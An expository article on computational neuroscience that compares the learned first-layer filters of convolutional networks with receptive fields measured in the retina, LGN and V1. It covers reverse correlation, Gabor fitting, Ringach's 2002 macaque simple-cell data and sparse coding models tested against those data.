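# Comparing the early filters of convolutional networks with receptive fields measured in the retina, thalamus and visual cortex

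## Filters, receptive fields and the measures used to compare them

Convolutional neural networks are programs that process images with filters, small grids of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers usually train them to classify labelled photographs, without specifying what the filters should look like. After training, many filters in the first layer are small striped patches, each with its own tilt. Many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cerebral cortex, likewise respond to light and dark stripes of one tilt at one place in the field of view. Researchers have long taken this similarity as a sign that networks and brains handle early vision in similar ways.

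The likeness between learned filters and receptive fields matters because nobody designed it. Earlier models of V1 started from hand-designed filters that copied the physiology. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) recounts that this worked for V1 but had limited success further along the visual pathway, so modellers began to train a network on a task first and only then compare its inner workings with neurons. Most of the difficulty in such a comparison is finding a description that fits both a neuron, which experimenters know only through its spikes, and a filter, whose weights can all be read directly.

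### Filters and channels

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of weights. The network places it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeats the calculation. For example, a filter with the weights (−1, 0, 1) applied to a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 gives 0, 40 and 40 at its three possible positions. This filter is a crude edge detector, because its output is zero where the brightness is constant and large where dark changes to light.

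In full, the response of filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$ is

$$r_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j}w_k(i,j,c)\,I(x+i,\,y+j,\,c)\Big)$$

where $I$ is the image, $c$ runs over the colours, $w_k$ holds the weights and $b_k$ is a learned constant, the bias. The maximum with zero (the "ReLU") removes negative values, rather as a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. The map of responses that one filter produces at all positions is a channel.

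The network in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) takes its channel numbers from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its first layer has 64 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, so each filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. Each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so a filter's weights can be displayed as a small colour picture of the pattern that activates the filter most strongly.

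The second layer has 192 filters of 5 × 5, each with 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 weights because the first layer has 64 channels. Each weight sets how strongly the response of one first-layer filter at one position raises or lowers the second-layer response. The weights don't correspond to pixels, so they have no brightness or colour. One can still plot them as 64 small grey squares, and Fleuret plots weights this way for a small network with 32 input channels in the course slides *Looking at parameters*. The result is hard to interpret because there are many squares and each one weights the output of another filter after a nonlinearity. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) similarly explain in *Visualizing Weights* that, for hidden layers generally, a plot of the weights between two channels means little until one knows what each channel detects. For this reason, the striped pictures in textbooks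 nearly always come from the first layer.

### Receptive fields in the retina, LGN and V1

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that affects it, together with the pattern of light and dark that raises or lowers its firing there. Retinal ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve, typically have round fields with two parts, a centre and a surround. Light in the centre of an ON-centre cell's field makes the cell fire more, and light in the surround makes it fire less. An OFF-centre cell has the opposite arrangement. Uniform light across the whole field produces only a weak response, because the two effects largely cancel. The optic nerve leads to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, where neurons have similar centre-surround fields.

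In V1 the fields change. A simple cell has elongated subfields lying side by side, alternately excited by light and by dark, so it responds to an edge or bar only at the right tilt and in the right place. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who first described these cells, proposed that a simple cell sums LGN neurons whose centres lie along a line. A complex cell also prefers one tilt, but it responds wherever in its field the light and dark stripes fall. The usual model of it takes two striped filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle in the position of their stripes and combines them as

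$$r_{\text{complex}}=\sqrt{r_{\text{even}}^2+r_{\text{odd}}^2}.$$

When a grating of parallel light and dark stripes drifts across the receptive field, one response falls as the other rises, and the sum of their squares stays the same.

To sort cells by that difference, physiologists show each cell a drifting grating of its preferred tilt and stripe width, then divide the part of the response that rises and falls with the passing stripes (F1) by the average response (F0). Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, counted a macaque neuron as simple when F1/F0 exceeded 1 and as complex otherwise. An ideal simple cell, a linear filter whose output is zero for half of each cycle, would have a ratio of π/2 (about 1.57), and an ideal complex cell would have a ratio of 0.

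A convolutional filter is applied across the whole image, but each visual neuron responds to only one part of the visual field, so the nearest counterpart to a channel is a cell type. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) note in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* that the retina has 20 to 30 types of ganglion cell, and that each type covers the whole visual field with copies of roughly the same receptive field. Researchers who compare 64 filters with 64 neurons are therefore comparing 64 kinds of unit with a sample of individual cells, and the number of neurons with a given receptive field shape can't be compared directly with the number of filters of that shape.

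### Reverse correlation

Early physiologists found receptive fields by moving spots and bars about by hand until the neuron fired. Reverse correlation uses random images instead. The experimenter shows a rapid sequence of noise patterns, records the spikes, and averages the images that came a fixed time before each spike. The average is bright where light made the neuron more likely to fire and grey where light made no difference.

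Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, credit the first such measurement in the cortex to Erich Sutter. In 1975 he recorded the position of a moving dot on one tape and the spikes of a cat neuron on another. He then played the tapes back with a delay of a few milliseconds between them and let each spike trigger a camera, so that the film added up the images. The film showed the elongated ON and OFF subfields that Hubel and Wiesel had described.

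Why the average should equal the receptive field is less obvious, since neurons are not linear. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, gives a short proof. Write the recent stimulus as a list of numbers $s$, each the deviation of one pixel at one moment from mean grey. Assume that the neuron weights these numbers by a fixed list $w$, its linear filter, adds them up, and converts the sum to a firing rate through some function $N$, which may include a threshold or a ceiling:

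$$R(s)=N(w\cdot s).$$

The spike-triggered average is the average of the stimuli, weighted by the number of spikes that followed each one. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, so that all stimuli of equal overall strength are equally likely, this average is proportional to $w$, whatever the shape of $N$. Every stimulus $s$ then has an equally likely mirror image $s^*$, with the same component along $w$ and the opposite component perpendicular to it. Because $w\cdot s = w\cdot s^*$, both stimuli produce the same firing rate and get the same weight on average, so their perpendicular components cancel and only a multiple of $w$ remains.

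For one ON-centre ganglion cell in the macaque retina, the average frame 45 milliseconds before a spike showed a bright patch with a faint darker ring around it. The stimulus had little influence beyond about 200 milliseconds before the spike. The measured receptive field therefore changes over time, whereas a filter in an image network is a single fixed pattern, so comparing them requires choosing one frame. Ringach chose the frame in which the map was strongest, which was 74 milliseconds before the spike for one cell with an oriented receptive field and 56 for one with a blob-shaped field. He also replaced the noise with a random sequence of gratings. Correlating spikes with gratings gives the receptive field as a sum of gratings instead of a sum of pixels, and the two forms are equivalent for a linear cell.

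The proof fails when the constant in front of $w$ is zero, as it is for complex cells in V1. This constant is proportional to the average of $(w\cdot s)\,N(w\cdot s)$. A complex cell responds equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative, so $N$ is symmetric, the positive and negative terms cancel, and the spike-triggered average is uniform grey. In a simulation of such a unit, *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.061 between the spike-triggered average and the true filter. A related method, spike-triggered covariance, looks for directions in which the stimuli before a spike vary more or less than the stimuli in general, and it recovered the filter with a correlation of 0.989. Published sets of V1 receptive fields obtained by averaging therefore contain simple cells, and comparisons based on them leave out complex cells.

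### The receptive field of a network unit

The weights of a first-layer filter can be viewed directly as an image, without probing the filter with noise, but those of a unit deeper in the network cannot. The standard method for deeper units is to compute the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the image, which is a map of how much the response changes when each pixel changes slightly. Software computes this map in a single pass. Lindsey and colleagues compute it at a blank image, in which all pixels are equal, and treat it as the unit's receptive field.

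The choice of a blank image matches the physiology, where noise flickers around a uniform grey. Suppose the noise is weak, with variance $\sigma^2$ at each pixel. Near the blank image, a smooth response is almost a straight-line function of the stimulus:

$$r(s)\approx r(0)+g\cdot s,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. Multiply by $s$ and average over the noise. The term with $r(0)$ vanishes, because the noise has mean zero, and the other term leaves $\sigma^2 g$, because different pixels are uncorrelated. Dividing by the mean response, which is close to $r(0)$, gives

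$$\text{spike-triggered average}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{r(0)}\,g.$$

The two maps differ only by a scale factor. The textbook draft *Neural Encoding II* (2000) defines the best linear predictor of a neuron's firing rate as its mean rate times the spike-triggered average, divided by $\sigma^2$. Substituting the expression above gives $g$.

With strong noise, the equality fails. For Gaussian noise of any strength, the average of $s\,r(s)$ equals $\sigma^2$ times the gradient averaged over all the noise images. The physiologist's map therefore averages the unit's local behaviour over many images, while the gradient at a blank image describes its behaviour only near that image. Koelling and Nykamp (2008), in *Computing linear approximations to nonlinear neuronal responses*, similarly describe a strongly nonlinear neuron with a linear model that holds only near one chosen stimulus.

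First-layer units need no approximation because their response is a weighted sum followed by a fixed function, as in the neuron of Chichilnisky's proof. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied the physiologists' procedure to small networks that classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs. They averaged a million noise images, weighting each by the unit's response, and recovered patterns that matched the learned weights. In the photograph network, they had to replace the ReLU with a smooth function because some units gave no usable map. The gradient method has the same weakness, since a first-layer ReLU unit with a negative bias has zero output and zero gradient at a blank image, even if its filter is clear.

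Cancellation also affects deeper units. Voss and colleagues describe units in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on. When gradients are used to trace these units back two layers, with the nonlinearities replaced by linear steps, the two cases cancel and the units appear indifferent to fine texture. Complex cells present the same problem. A highly selective unit may therefore produce a map without structure.

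### Formulas for centre-surround and striped fields

Once there is a map for each neuron and each filter, researchers fit a formula to it, so that a few numbers stand for the whole picture. Centre-surround fields usually get a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a broader one:

$$D(r)=\frac{A_c}{2\pi\sigma_c^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{A_s}{2\pi\sigma_s^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma_s^2},\qquad \sigma_s>\sigma_c.$$

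Here $r$ is the distance from the middle of the receptive field, $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ are the widths of the centre and the surround, and $A_c$ and $A_s$ are their total strengths. The response to uniform light is proportional to $A_c-A_s$, so the formula can describe a cell whose surround cancels the centre completely or only in part.

The Laplacian of a Gaussian is a stiffer relative. It is the sum of the second derivatives of a single bump $G$ of width $\sigma$ in the horizontal and vertical directions:

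$$\nabla^2G(r)=\frac{r^2-2\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\,G(r),\qquad G(r)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

As written, the Laplacian of a Gaussian is an OFF-centre field, negative in the middle and positive beyond $r=\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and a minus sign turns it into an ON-centre one. Its only adjustable parameters are width and amplitude. Centre and surround always balance, so uniform light gives no response. A difference of Gaussians with similar widths and equal strengths is nearly the same function. A good fit by the Laplacian is a stronger result than an equally good fit by a difference of Gaussians, because the Laplacian has fewer adjustable parameters.

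For simple cells the standard description is the Gabor function, a grating of stripes that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope:

$$h(x',y')=A\,\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{x'}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_x}\right)^2-\left(\frac{y'}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_y}\right)^2\right]\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi).$$

The coordinates $x'$ and $y'$ are the ordinary ones, moved to the centre $(x_0,y_0)$ of the field and turned by the angle $\theta$, so that $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ along them:

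$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta.$$

The widths of the envelope in the two directions are $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, and $A$ is the amplitude. The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, or per pixel in a network. The spatial phase $\varphi$ sets the position of the stripes under the envelope. At $\varphi=0$ a stripe is centered and the field is even-symmetric, meaning it is the same on both sides. At $\varphi=\pi/2$ the border between a light and a dark stripe is centered, and the field is odd-symmetric and acts as an edge detector.

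Fitting a Gabor function to a map gives eight parameters even when the map is pure noise, so the quality of the fit needs to be checked. For each neuron, Ringach reported the share of variance that the Gabor function failed to explain, after subtracting an estimate of measurement noise. He took that estimate from the map at zero delay, when the image on the screen could not yet have affected the cell. Network filters have no measurement noise, and some studies keep only the filters that fit best. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, from 2021, analyses the 48 filters that correlate most strongly with their fitted Gabor functions. This is reasonable for assigning each filter a position and an orientation, but it would bias a study of how V1-like a layer is, because it leaves out the filters that Gabor functions fit poorly.

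### The (n_x, n_y) plane and folded phase

Most of the eight numbers say nothing about the kind of field one is looking at. Two cells with the same stripes at different places or tilts belong to the same family. Ringach therefore reduced each field to

$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f,$$

the width and length of the envelope in units of the grating's period. Plotted against each other, they form the (n_x, n_y) plane. Position, tilt, amplitude and phase do not enter. Size drops out as well, because enlarging a field by some factor multiplies both widths by that factor and divides the frequency by it.

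A neuron whose envelope has $\sigma_x=0.1°$ and $\sigma_y=0.15°$, with a grating of 4 cycles per degree, has $n_x=0.1\times4=0.4$ and $n_y=0.15\times4=0.6$. A network filter with $\sigma_x=2$ pixels, $\sigma_y=3$ pixels and 0.2 cycles per pixel has the same values, $2\times0.2=0.4$ and $3\times0.2=0.6$, even though it is measured in pixels rather than degrees. The envelope is visible out to about two $\sigma_x$ on either side, a width that contains $4\times0.4=1.6$ cycles, or roughly three stripes. The example is realistic. The model of V1 simple cells in *Object recognition in primates* (2024) uses an envelope 40 per cent as wide as the grating's period, a figure chosen to represent both macaque and cat neurons.

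Points near the origin represent blobs, whose envelopes are too small to hold one full stripe and its neighbours. Points far to the right represent filters or receptive fields with many stripes, and points high up represent those with long stripes.

The plane does not show absolute size. The neuron's stripes repeat every quarter of a degree and the filter's repeat every 5 pixels. Whether these distances are equal depends on how many degrees one assumes a pixel covers, which the network's training does not determine. Two populations can therefore overlap perfectly in the plane even if one responds to detail ten times finer than the other.

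The pixel grid adds another distortion. An 11 × 11 filter reaches only 5 pixels from its middle. Along the stripes, the envelope of the example filter has fallen to only about a quarter of its peak at the edge of the grid, and a longer field would be cut off well before it faded. The missing part then has to be extrapolated, which makes $n_y$ less certain than $n_x$. The 3 × 3 filters of many later networks have only nine pixels, which is hardly enough for a fit.

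Phase needs a separate treatment. Adding $\pi$ to $\varphi$ turns light stripes into dark ones, and changing its sign reflects the field from left to right, and neither changes the basic shape. Ringach folds all such variants together with

$$\hat\varphi=\arg\big(|\cos\varphi|+i\,|\sin\varphi|\big),$$

which maps every angle into the range from 0 to $\pi/2$. Phases of 20°, 160°, 200° and 340° all become 20°. An ON-centre and an OFF-centre blob both end at 0, and an edge detector at $\pi/2$ regardless of which side is the bright one. For blobs the number carries little information, because a grating that hardly changes within the envelope lets the fit trade phase against amplitude with almost no effect on the picture. A histogram of folded phases therefore tells most about cells and filters with several stripes.

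### Three kinds of comparison

Studies of how closely networks resemble the early visual system compare the shapes of filters and receptive fields, the distributions of tuning properties, or the responses to images. A network can match the visual system well on any one of these measures and badly on the others.

The most direct method is to compare shapes. It fits the same formula to the filters and to the measured receptive fields, then checks whether the fitted parameters overlap, as Ringach did when he tested two theories of V1 against his recordings. This can show in detail how the two differ, for instance that the filters have more stripes than the receptive fields. It works only for units that a single linear map describes well, which in practice means cells in the retina and LGN, simple cells in V1, and units in roughly the first layer of a network.

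Tuning properties can be measured without inspecting weights, so they extend the comparison to complex cells and deeper layers. The experimenter shows the network the same gratings that physiologists show animals and measures the same properties: each unit's preferred orientation, the range of orientations that drive it, its preferred spatial frequency and its F1/F0 ratio. The whole distribution of each property is then compared with the distribution in V1. This is a demanding test, because a network may contain every kind of cell found in V1 but in the wrong proportions. Properties that involve degrees of visual angle also depend on how many degrees each pixel is taken to represent.

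The third approach measures how well a network predicts recorded activity, without describing the filters or receptive fields themselves. To measure neural predictivity, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the responses in one network layer, then correlate its predictions with the neuron's responses to images left out of the fit. They usually also correct the score for how much the neuron's responses vary when the same image is shown again. Celeghin and colleagues summarise the broad finding that early layers best predict V1, intermediate layers best predict V4 (a later area tuned to curved shapes), and top layers best predict the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. The website Brain-Score ranks networks on such tests.

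A high regression score shows that a layer contains the information a neuron carries in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but it leaves open whether any unit in the layer has a receptive field like the neuron's. An idealised simple cell is itself a weighted sum of pixels, so with enough images a regression on raw pixels would predict it perfectly, although no single pixel has a preferred orientation. The regressions can also draw on many responses. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, for example, uses as a baseline a hand-built model of V1 that produces 60 × 50 × 50 = 150,000 numbers for one greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels.

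Representational similarity analysis avoids fitting weights. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how differently a population responds to the two. This gives one table of distances for the brain and another for the network layer, which the researcher then correlates. Since the tables contain only relations between images, one can compare a monkey's spikes with a human brain scan, or either with a network, without deciding which unit corresponds to which neuron. However, the tables don't show what individual units respond to. For example, replacing the responses of two neurons, $a$ and $b$, with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ changes both receptive fields but leaves every Euclidean distance between images unchanged.

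## The macaque measurements of 2002 and the sparse coding models tested against them

Most comparisons of receptive-field shape in V1 rely on measurements of macaque simple cells that Ringach published in 2002. He used them to test two theories of why V1 has striped receptive fields, found that neither fitted, and put the data online as a benchmark. Modellers have since tested new theories against his data, and other researchers have plotted the filters of convolutional networks on the same axes.

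### How Ringach selected and measured the cells

Ringach recorded single neurons in anaesthetised, paralysed macaques. He covered the eye that drove the neuron less and used drifting gratings to find the orientation, spatial frequency and speed it preferred. He then mapped the receptive fields of the simple cells, those with F1/F0 above 1, by reverse correlation with random gratings that varied in orientation, spatial frequency and phase.

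Small eye movements can ruin such a map, and the paralysing drug does not always prevent them. Neurons with receptive fields slightly away from the centre of gaze typically prefer about 4 cycles per degree, so one cycle is 15 minutes of arc wide (a minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree). If the eye moves by 2 minutes of arc, the stripes shift by 2/15 of a cycle, or 48° of phase, which is more than half the 90° difference between an even-symmetric field and an odd-symmetric one.

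Ringach showed each neuron drifting gratings before and after the mapping, and kept it only if the timing of its response stayed steady from cycle to cycle. Where he had enough data, he also fitted Gabor functions separately to the first and second halves of the recording, and dropped the neuron if the position or the phase differed significantly. These checks left 70 of the 107 measurements.

The set also leaves out neurons whose phase drifted. In a minority of simple cells, mostly those that respond to one direction of motion, the stripes slide steadily under the envelope during the response, so no single phase describes the field. Ringach kept only neurons whose fitted phase stayed within 20° during the central 15 milliseconds of the response. He did not exclude every direction-selective cell, because he had seen macaque simple cells that preferred one direction but whose fields did not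 appear to drift.

### One curve of shapes and two clusters of phases

Gabor functions described the 70 fields well. In the (n_x, n_y) plane the points lay close to a single curve, so fields with more stripes also had longer stripes. A single number, the position along the curve, therefore roughly describes the shape of a macaque simple cell's field. The fields near the origin were blob-like, and their cells responded to a wide range of tilts and to coarse patterns as well as to stripes. Other recordings had found many broadly tuned cells like these in every layer of macaque V1.

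The folded phases formed two clusters, one near even symmetry and one near odd symmetry. A single-peaked distribution would produce such a pattern by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, according to a statistical test for two peaks. The fits were precise enough to support this result, with a median confidence interval of about 9°. Ringach then split the cells at their median distance from the origin of the plane, 0.43. Cells nearer the origin tended to be even-symmetric, as blobs must be, and cells farther out tended to be odd-symmetric. Part of the two-peaked pattern therefore reflects a mixture of blobs and edge detectors.

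In earlier work on cats, Jones and Palmer (1987) mapped simple cells with small spots of light and fitted Gabor functions so closely that they could not distinguish the remaining error from random noise. Unlike Ringach, they found phases spread evenly between even and odd. When Ringach replotted their cells in the (n_x, n_y) plane, the cat and macaque points largely overlapped, though the cat points lay slightly to the left, suggesting that cat cells had fewer stripes.

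To check that his method did not create the phase clusters, Ringach simulated cells with random phases and several firing thresholds, then mapped and fitted them in the same way. The estimated phases showed no bias towards even or odd symmetry. He suggested that the cat studies had blurred a real pattern. Only one cat group had allowed for fields that change during the response, and it had reduced each field to a one-dimensional profile, which gives noisier phases. Jones and Palmer had fitted the full two-dimensional field but had not allowed for such changes. Unnoticed eye movements could also have blurred the phases, or cats and macaques may really differ. Ringach recorded only from macaques, so he could not tell which explanation was right.

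### Independent component analysis and sparse coding

The two theories that Ringach tested assume that V1 represents natural images efficiently. Both describe a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of small patterns, the basis functions $\phi_i$:

$$I(x,y)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)+\varepsilon(x,y).$$

Each coefficient $a_i$ stands for the activity of one neuron, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. An algorithm adjusts the basis functions over many unlabelled patches until the coefficients have a chosen statistical property.

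Independent component analysis (ICA) seeks coefficients that are as statistically independent of one another as possible. It normally uses as many basis functions as pixels and reconstructs each patch exactly. Sparse coding seeks coefficients that are mostly close to zero for any one patch, with a few large exceptions. It normally uses more basis functions than pixels (an overcomplete representation), so many combinations can reproduce the same patch, and the algorithm picks a sparse one. In their 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field trained such a model on natural images and obtained small striped patterns like the receptive fields of simple cells.

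Those patterns are basis functions, whereas recordings measure receptive fields, so the two cannot be compared directly. A basis function is what a neuron's activity adds to the reconstructed image, and a receptive field is the pattern that drives the neuron. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the basis functions are (1, 0) and (1, 1). With coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$, the pixel values are $I_1=a_1+a_2$ and $I_2=a_2$, so $a_1=I_1-I_2$ and $a_2=I_2$. The first neuron adds light to a single pixel, yet its receptive field is (1, −1), an edge detector.

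For ICA, the same calculation works at any size. If the matrix $\Phi$ holds the basis functions as columns, the receptive fields are the rows of its inverse. An overcomplete $\Phi$ has no inverse, and the coefficients in sparse coding come from a network that settles over time according to

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\Phi^{T}(I-\Phi a)-\lambda S'(a).$$

The first term raises a coefficient when its basis function resembles the part of the image not yet explained. The second term, in which $S$ is the penalty on activity and $\lambda$ its strength, pulls every coefficient towards zero. Simulating a mapping experiment on this network gives the receptive fields, but is slow.

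In his appendix, Ringach derived a shortcut. Mapping stimuli are weak variations around mean grey, so the coefficients stay close to zero. There the slope of the penalty is nearly a straight line, $\lambda S'(a)\approx\beta a$, with $\beta=\lambda S''(0)$. Setting $da/dt$ to zero and solving for $a$ gives

$$a=(\Phi^{T}\Phi+\beta\mathbf{1})^{-1}\Phi^{T}I,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix and $I$ now holds deviations from grey. Each row of the matrix in front of $I$ is one neuron's receptive field. If $\Phi^{T}$ stood alone, every receptive field would equal its basis function. The inverse corrects for overlap between basis functions, and with a square $\Phi$ and $\beta=0$ the whole expression reduces to $\Phi^{-1}$, the ICA result. Ringach compared these fields with ones that Olshausen had obtained by simulating a mapping experiment with small spots, and found a correlation of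 0.89 at $\beta=0.1$. The approximation resembles the gradient at a blank image, since both describe a nonlinear system by its behaviour near uniform grey.

### Too many stripes and almost no blobs

Ringach fitted Gabor functions to ICA filters from van Hateren's group and to the simulated sparse coding fields from Olshausen. The ICA filters fell into one small region of the (n_x, n_y) plane, to the right of the macaque cells. They were nearly copies of one another at different positions, orientations and sizes, and they had more stripes than real fields. The sparse coding fields were more varied, but the great majority also lay to the right of the data. Neither model produced a significant number of blobs. The only agreement was that the sparse coding fields tended to be odd-symmetric, like the macaque cells far from the origin.

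A later model failed in the same way. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) plotted its model's fields against those of the same macaque cells. The model produced oriented fields with several stripes, but no round ones.

Ringach thought it premature to reject the principle of efficient coding because of the mismatch, since nobody had thoroughly explored the modelling choices that affect the predicted fields. These include how the images are processed before training, which images are used, which algorithm finds the basis functions, and whether the input is still pictures or film. He also raised the more basic possibility that simple cells do not serve to represent the whole image, and he noted that squared error, the usual measure of how well a model reproduces an image, is known to be a poor measure of how similar two images look to people.

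### Models that came closer

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the mismatch to the definition of sparseness. Their models minimise

$$E=\tfrac12\sum_k(I_k-\hat I_k)^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i),$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstructed patch. Olshausen and Field's penalty, $S(a)=\log(1+a^2/\sigma^2)$, is "soft": it favours small activities but lets many neurons be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer's "hard" penalty charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every active neuron, however active it is. With basis functions of unit length, switching on a neuron with coefficient $a$ can reduce the error term by at most $a^2/2$. This is worth the price only if $|a|>\sqrt{2\lambda}$. At the value they used for the comparison, $\lambda=0.31$, no neuron should be active at a strength between 0 and about 0.79.

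Rehn and Sommer trained both versions on 16 × 16 patches of natural images, with three times as many neurons as pixels. They first whitened the images, which weakens coarse patterns so that every spatial frequency has roughly equal strength. Modellers treat this step as a crude stand-in for the retina and LGN. The soft model again produced edge detectors without blobs. The hard model's fields ranged from blobs to fields with many stripes, and their distribution in the (n_x, n_y) plane closely matched that of the macaque cells. The hard model also reproduced the clusters of even and odd symmetry, though in exaggerated form. Rehn and Sommer attributed the variety to the small number of active neurons, since each neuron then learns from a small, tightly selected sample of patches.

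The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the one whose fields best matched the monkey data. But they tuned the soft model the same way and it still failed, so their comparison does show that the form of the penalty matters.

It left open whether a network could learn such fields in a way that real synapses might. In Rehn and Sommer's rule, the change in one connection depends on the activity and the fields of many other neurons. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, built a network called SAILnet whose connections change using only what is available at the synapse. Its neurons fire discrete spikes and learn by three rules:

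$$\Delta Q_{ik}=\eta_1 n_i(I_k-n_iQ_{ik}),\qquad \Delta W_{im}=\eta_2(n_in_m-p^2),\qquad \Delta T_i=\eta_3(n_i-p).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of spikes that neuron $i$ fires in response to a patch, $Q_{ik}$ is its connection from pixel $k$, $W_{im}$ is the inhibition between neurons $i$ and $m$, $T_i$ is the firing threshold, and the $\eta$s are learning rates. The rule for $Q$ strengthens connections from pixels that are bright when the neuron fires. The rule for $W$ increases inhibition between neurons that fire together too often, and the rule for $T$ keeps every neuron firing near the target rate $p$.

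Zylberberg and colleagues set $p$ to 0.05 spikes per neuron per patch and used 1,536 neurons for 256-pixel patches, or six per pixel. The whole network therefore fires about 75 spikes per patch on average. Because spikes are rare and come in whole numbers, few neurons are active at once, so the network has hard sparseness without an explicit penalty. After learning, the average change in $Q_{ik}$ is zero, so $Q_{ik}=\langle n_iI_k\rangle/\langle n_i^2\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote averages over patches. This is the spike-triggered average up to a scale factor, so for stimuli like the training images each neuron's receptive field matches its input weights.

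The model's fields included blobs, Gabor-like patches and long edge detectors, and in the (n_x, n_y) plane they covered the whole region of the macaque cells. Every recorded shape therefore has a counterpart in the model, but the shapes may not occur in the right proportions. The plot shows only the 299 of 1,536 model neurons that passed checks on the quality of the Gabor fit and on distance from the edge of the patch. Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge that a Gabor function cannot describe a centre-surround field accurately, so the checks may have removed some of the round fields that earlier models had failed to produce.

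Models built on other principles also learned fields similar to those measured in macaques. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) describes models that assign probabilities to images instead of reconstructing them, and many of their fields lie near the macaque data. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) describes a more detailed spiking model of V1 that also learned blobs and Gabor-like fields. Gabor functions fitted the fields of 369 of its 400 excitatory neurons with an error below 10 per cent.

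In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand and colleagues trained about 60,000 models with five algorithms and kept the settings that best matched recordings. The algorithms were ICA, sparse coding, two kinds of neural network, and K-means clustering, which sorts patches into groups and uses the average of each group as a pattern. All five gave very similar results. They roughly matched macaque distributions of orientation tuning, field length and aspect ratio, but not of preferred spatial frequency. In the (n_x, n_y) plane, their fields stayed within the macaque range but varied less than those of the cells, and all five lacked the blobs near the origin even though their settings had been chosen to fit the recordings.

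Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, questioned the assumption, shared by all these reconstruction models, that basis functions add together. In a real scene, a nearer object hides what is behind it, so their patterns of light do not add up. They therefore built a model in which each pixel takes its value from whichever active basis function is strongest there, and compared it with a linear model that sums the basis functions but is otherwise identical. In both models, a unit is either on or off, and the fitting procedure estimates the sparseness from the images. Rehn and Sommer had instead chosen the sparseness to match the monkey data, which Bornschein and colleagues criticise because a value chosen that way is unlikely to be the best one for the images.

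The occlusion model used four to five units per patch, compared with seven to eight for the linear model, and it produced a much larger share of round, or "globular", fields in every experiment and control. Bornschein and colleagues attribute the difference in fields to how the models combine units. Two striped patterns of different tilt, added together and scaled down, make something close to a round spot, so a linear model with adjustable coefficients can build spots out of stripes and needs no separate units for them. The occlusion model takes the stronger value at each pixel, which cannot turn stripes into a spot, so it has to learn round fields.

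The share of globular fields in macaques was well above the linear model's and somewhat below the occlusion model's. The occlusion model reconstructed images less accurately. On four example patches, its normalised error was 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for the linear model with on-off units and 0.08 to 0.12 for standard sparse coding. These figures use only the most likely set of active units for each patch, but they fit Ringach's suggestion that simple cells may not exist to reproduce the whole image.

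### Why different objectives give similar fields

Models optimised for independence, sparse reconstruction, good clusters or assigning a probability to each image all produce localised striped fields, so a match with V1 cannot show which of these objectives, if any, shaped the cortex. The models share an input: photographs whitened to remove most of the correlation between pairs of pixels. Much of the structure that remains is edges. A striped filter responds weakly to most patches and strongly to a few, and all of these algorithms favour such responses in some form. Striped fields are therefore better evidence about natural images, and about this broad preference for rare strong responses, than about any particular theory.

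Data from animals raised with abnormal vision do not distinguish between the theories either. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (2013), Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill applied three sparse coding models to six such conditions, and all three matched the observed changes about equally well. Saxe and colleagues simulated the vision of kittens raised in goggles that let through mainly one orientation. All five algorithms developed more units than normal tuned to that orientation, as the cortex of real kittens does.

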